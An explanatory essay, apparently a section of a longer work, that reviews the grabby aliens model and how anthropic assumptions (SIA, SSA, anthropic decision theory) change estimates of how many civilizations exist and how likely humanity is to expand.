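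The second estimate assumes only that humans might become grabby, and that our place and time are typical of where and when such civilizations start. For the third, simulations show why slow expansion doesn't fit what we observe. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three quarters of new grabby civilizations would already see another one, usually covering a patch of sky much larger than the full Moon.

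Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We could therefore see no sign of these civilizations even if they already control almost half the universe.

### How many quiet civilizations?

The model also includes *R*, the number of civilizations that stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby. A civilization's chance of becoming grabby is 1/*R*, which corresponds to *q*. Because the model fixes how common grabby civilizations are, quiet ones can be common only if *R* is large.

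| What we want to expect at least once | *R* must be above | *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet civilization whose light is reaching us now | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Another civilization at any time in our Galaxy's past | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A quiet civilization active in our Galaxy now | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that quiet civilizations last a million years, so shorter lifetimes would require an even larger *R*. To expect ten times as many civilizations, we need an *R* ten times larger. Expecting a million civilizations in our Galaxy's past would therefore require a *q* below about 10⁻¹⁰.

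One of the researchers asked Twitter users about humanity's prospects, and their median answer corresponded to an *R* of about 2.5, or a 40% chance of becoming grabby. If that is right, our Galaxy has probably never had another civilization, so there are no failed ones here to explain. Conversely, if the Galaxy has produced many civilizations, we have little chance of becoming grabby. Hanson and colleagues point out that SIA favors larger values of *R* in proportion to their size, which is the same argument Grace makes.

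The estimates depend on our ability to see alien regions, but the machines described in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* would be hard to see. Hanson and colleagues allow that aliens may change their regions in subtle ways that we have missed. If so, the absence of visible regions would no longer show that expansion is fast, and astronomers might find long circular arcs in the sky where alien territory ends. Their model still assumes that we would notice if we lived inside such a region.

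### Which observers should we count?

The Center on Long-Term Risk rebuilt Hanson and colleagues' model and disputes its main conclusion. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a reference class of civilizations that haven't become grabby. With the same class and a prior close to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's, the new model gives an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), that chance is below 0.1%.

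The difference arises because a deadline isn't the only way to make us typical. Planets around long-lived stars might be uninhabitable, or there might be few hard steps. Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. They estimate the number of steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, then find that we are early by comparing us with civilizations on all planets. We wouldn't look especially early if they used only the first group. If they used only the second and thought planets could last for trillions of years, our early arrival would itself be evidence for fewer hard steps. The SSA result would shift back toward grabby civilizations if astronomers showed that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

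Barta (2023) raises a related problem in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*. If grabby civilizations fill the universe with observers, nearly every observer will belong to one. Under SSA, we should then be surprised that we don't, just as Hanson and colleagues are surprised that we don't live around a long-lived red star. Hanson and colleagues could leave grabby observers out of the reference class because we know that we aren't grabby. But the same reasoning would also exclude everyone who orbits a red star, and then there would be no early arrival to explain.

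Barta considers several ways around the objection, but finds none of them very appealing. They include self-replicating machines that spread without any observers, and grabby aliens that behave like people but have no conscious experience. The machine scenario is less strange than he suggests, since many people expect machines to do the travelling, but it works only if almost none of those machines, or the beings they later create, count as observers. The objection doesn't apply to someone who uses SIA, which counts only observers in our situation, regardless of how many others exist.

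### Finnveden's estimate

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) works out what SIA and the silence imply for our descendants. SIA favors as many civilizations as possible, and the silence limits how many could have expanded, so the two leave a fairly narrow range. The main calculation assumes that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. On average, probes from Earth then arrive first in only 5% of the space they could reach, and others would eventually have settled 64% of that 5% if we had never existed. Someone who had worked on the subject with Bostrom commented that the figures seemed right to within a few powers of ten, but was less sure of the exact values.

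These figures describe what to expect if expansion is reasonably common, so they don't show that *q* is large enough for anyone to expand. Finnveden left out cases in which hardly any civilization ever expands, because we would then have little influence over the distant future. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly assumed that at least 1% of civilizations become grabby.

Finnveden prefers Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which you choose as if you were deciding for every copy of yourself. It doesn't treat our existence as extra evidence for a crowded universe. Suppose *q* is ten times smaller and civilizations like ours are ten times more common. Ten times as many copies of you make the same decision, but each has a tenth of the chance of affecting a civilization that expands. These effects roughly cancel for someone who wants to do the most total good over the long run, so Grace's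 argument gives such a person little extra reason to act as if the filter were late.

### What changes with the rule

The last row of this table uses Center on Long-Term Risk's middle prior.

| Conclusion | SIA | SSA, counting only civilizations at our stage | SSA, counting grabby descendants too |
|---|---|---|---|
| If *K* is very large and expansion is visible, *q* is tiny | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *K* is probably large | Yes, unless most observers like us are simulated | No | No |
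| We are less likely to expand than we would otherwise think | Yes, with the same exception | No | Yes, unless most observers like us are simulated |
| Chance that we are not alone in the observable universe | Above 99% | 15% | 11% |

Only the first conclusion holds under every rule, and it implies nothing about how many civilizations there have been. Our existence makes a large *K* probable only if we accept SIA and assume that simulations don't contain most observers like us.
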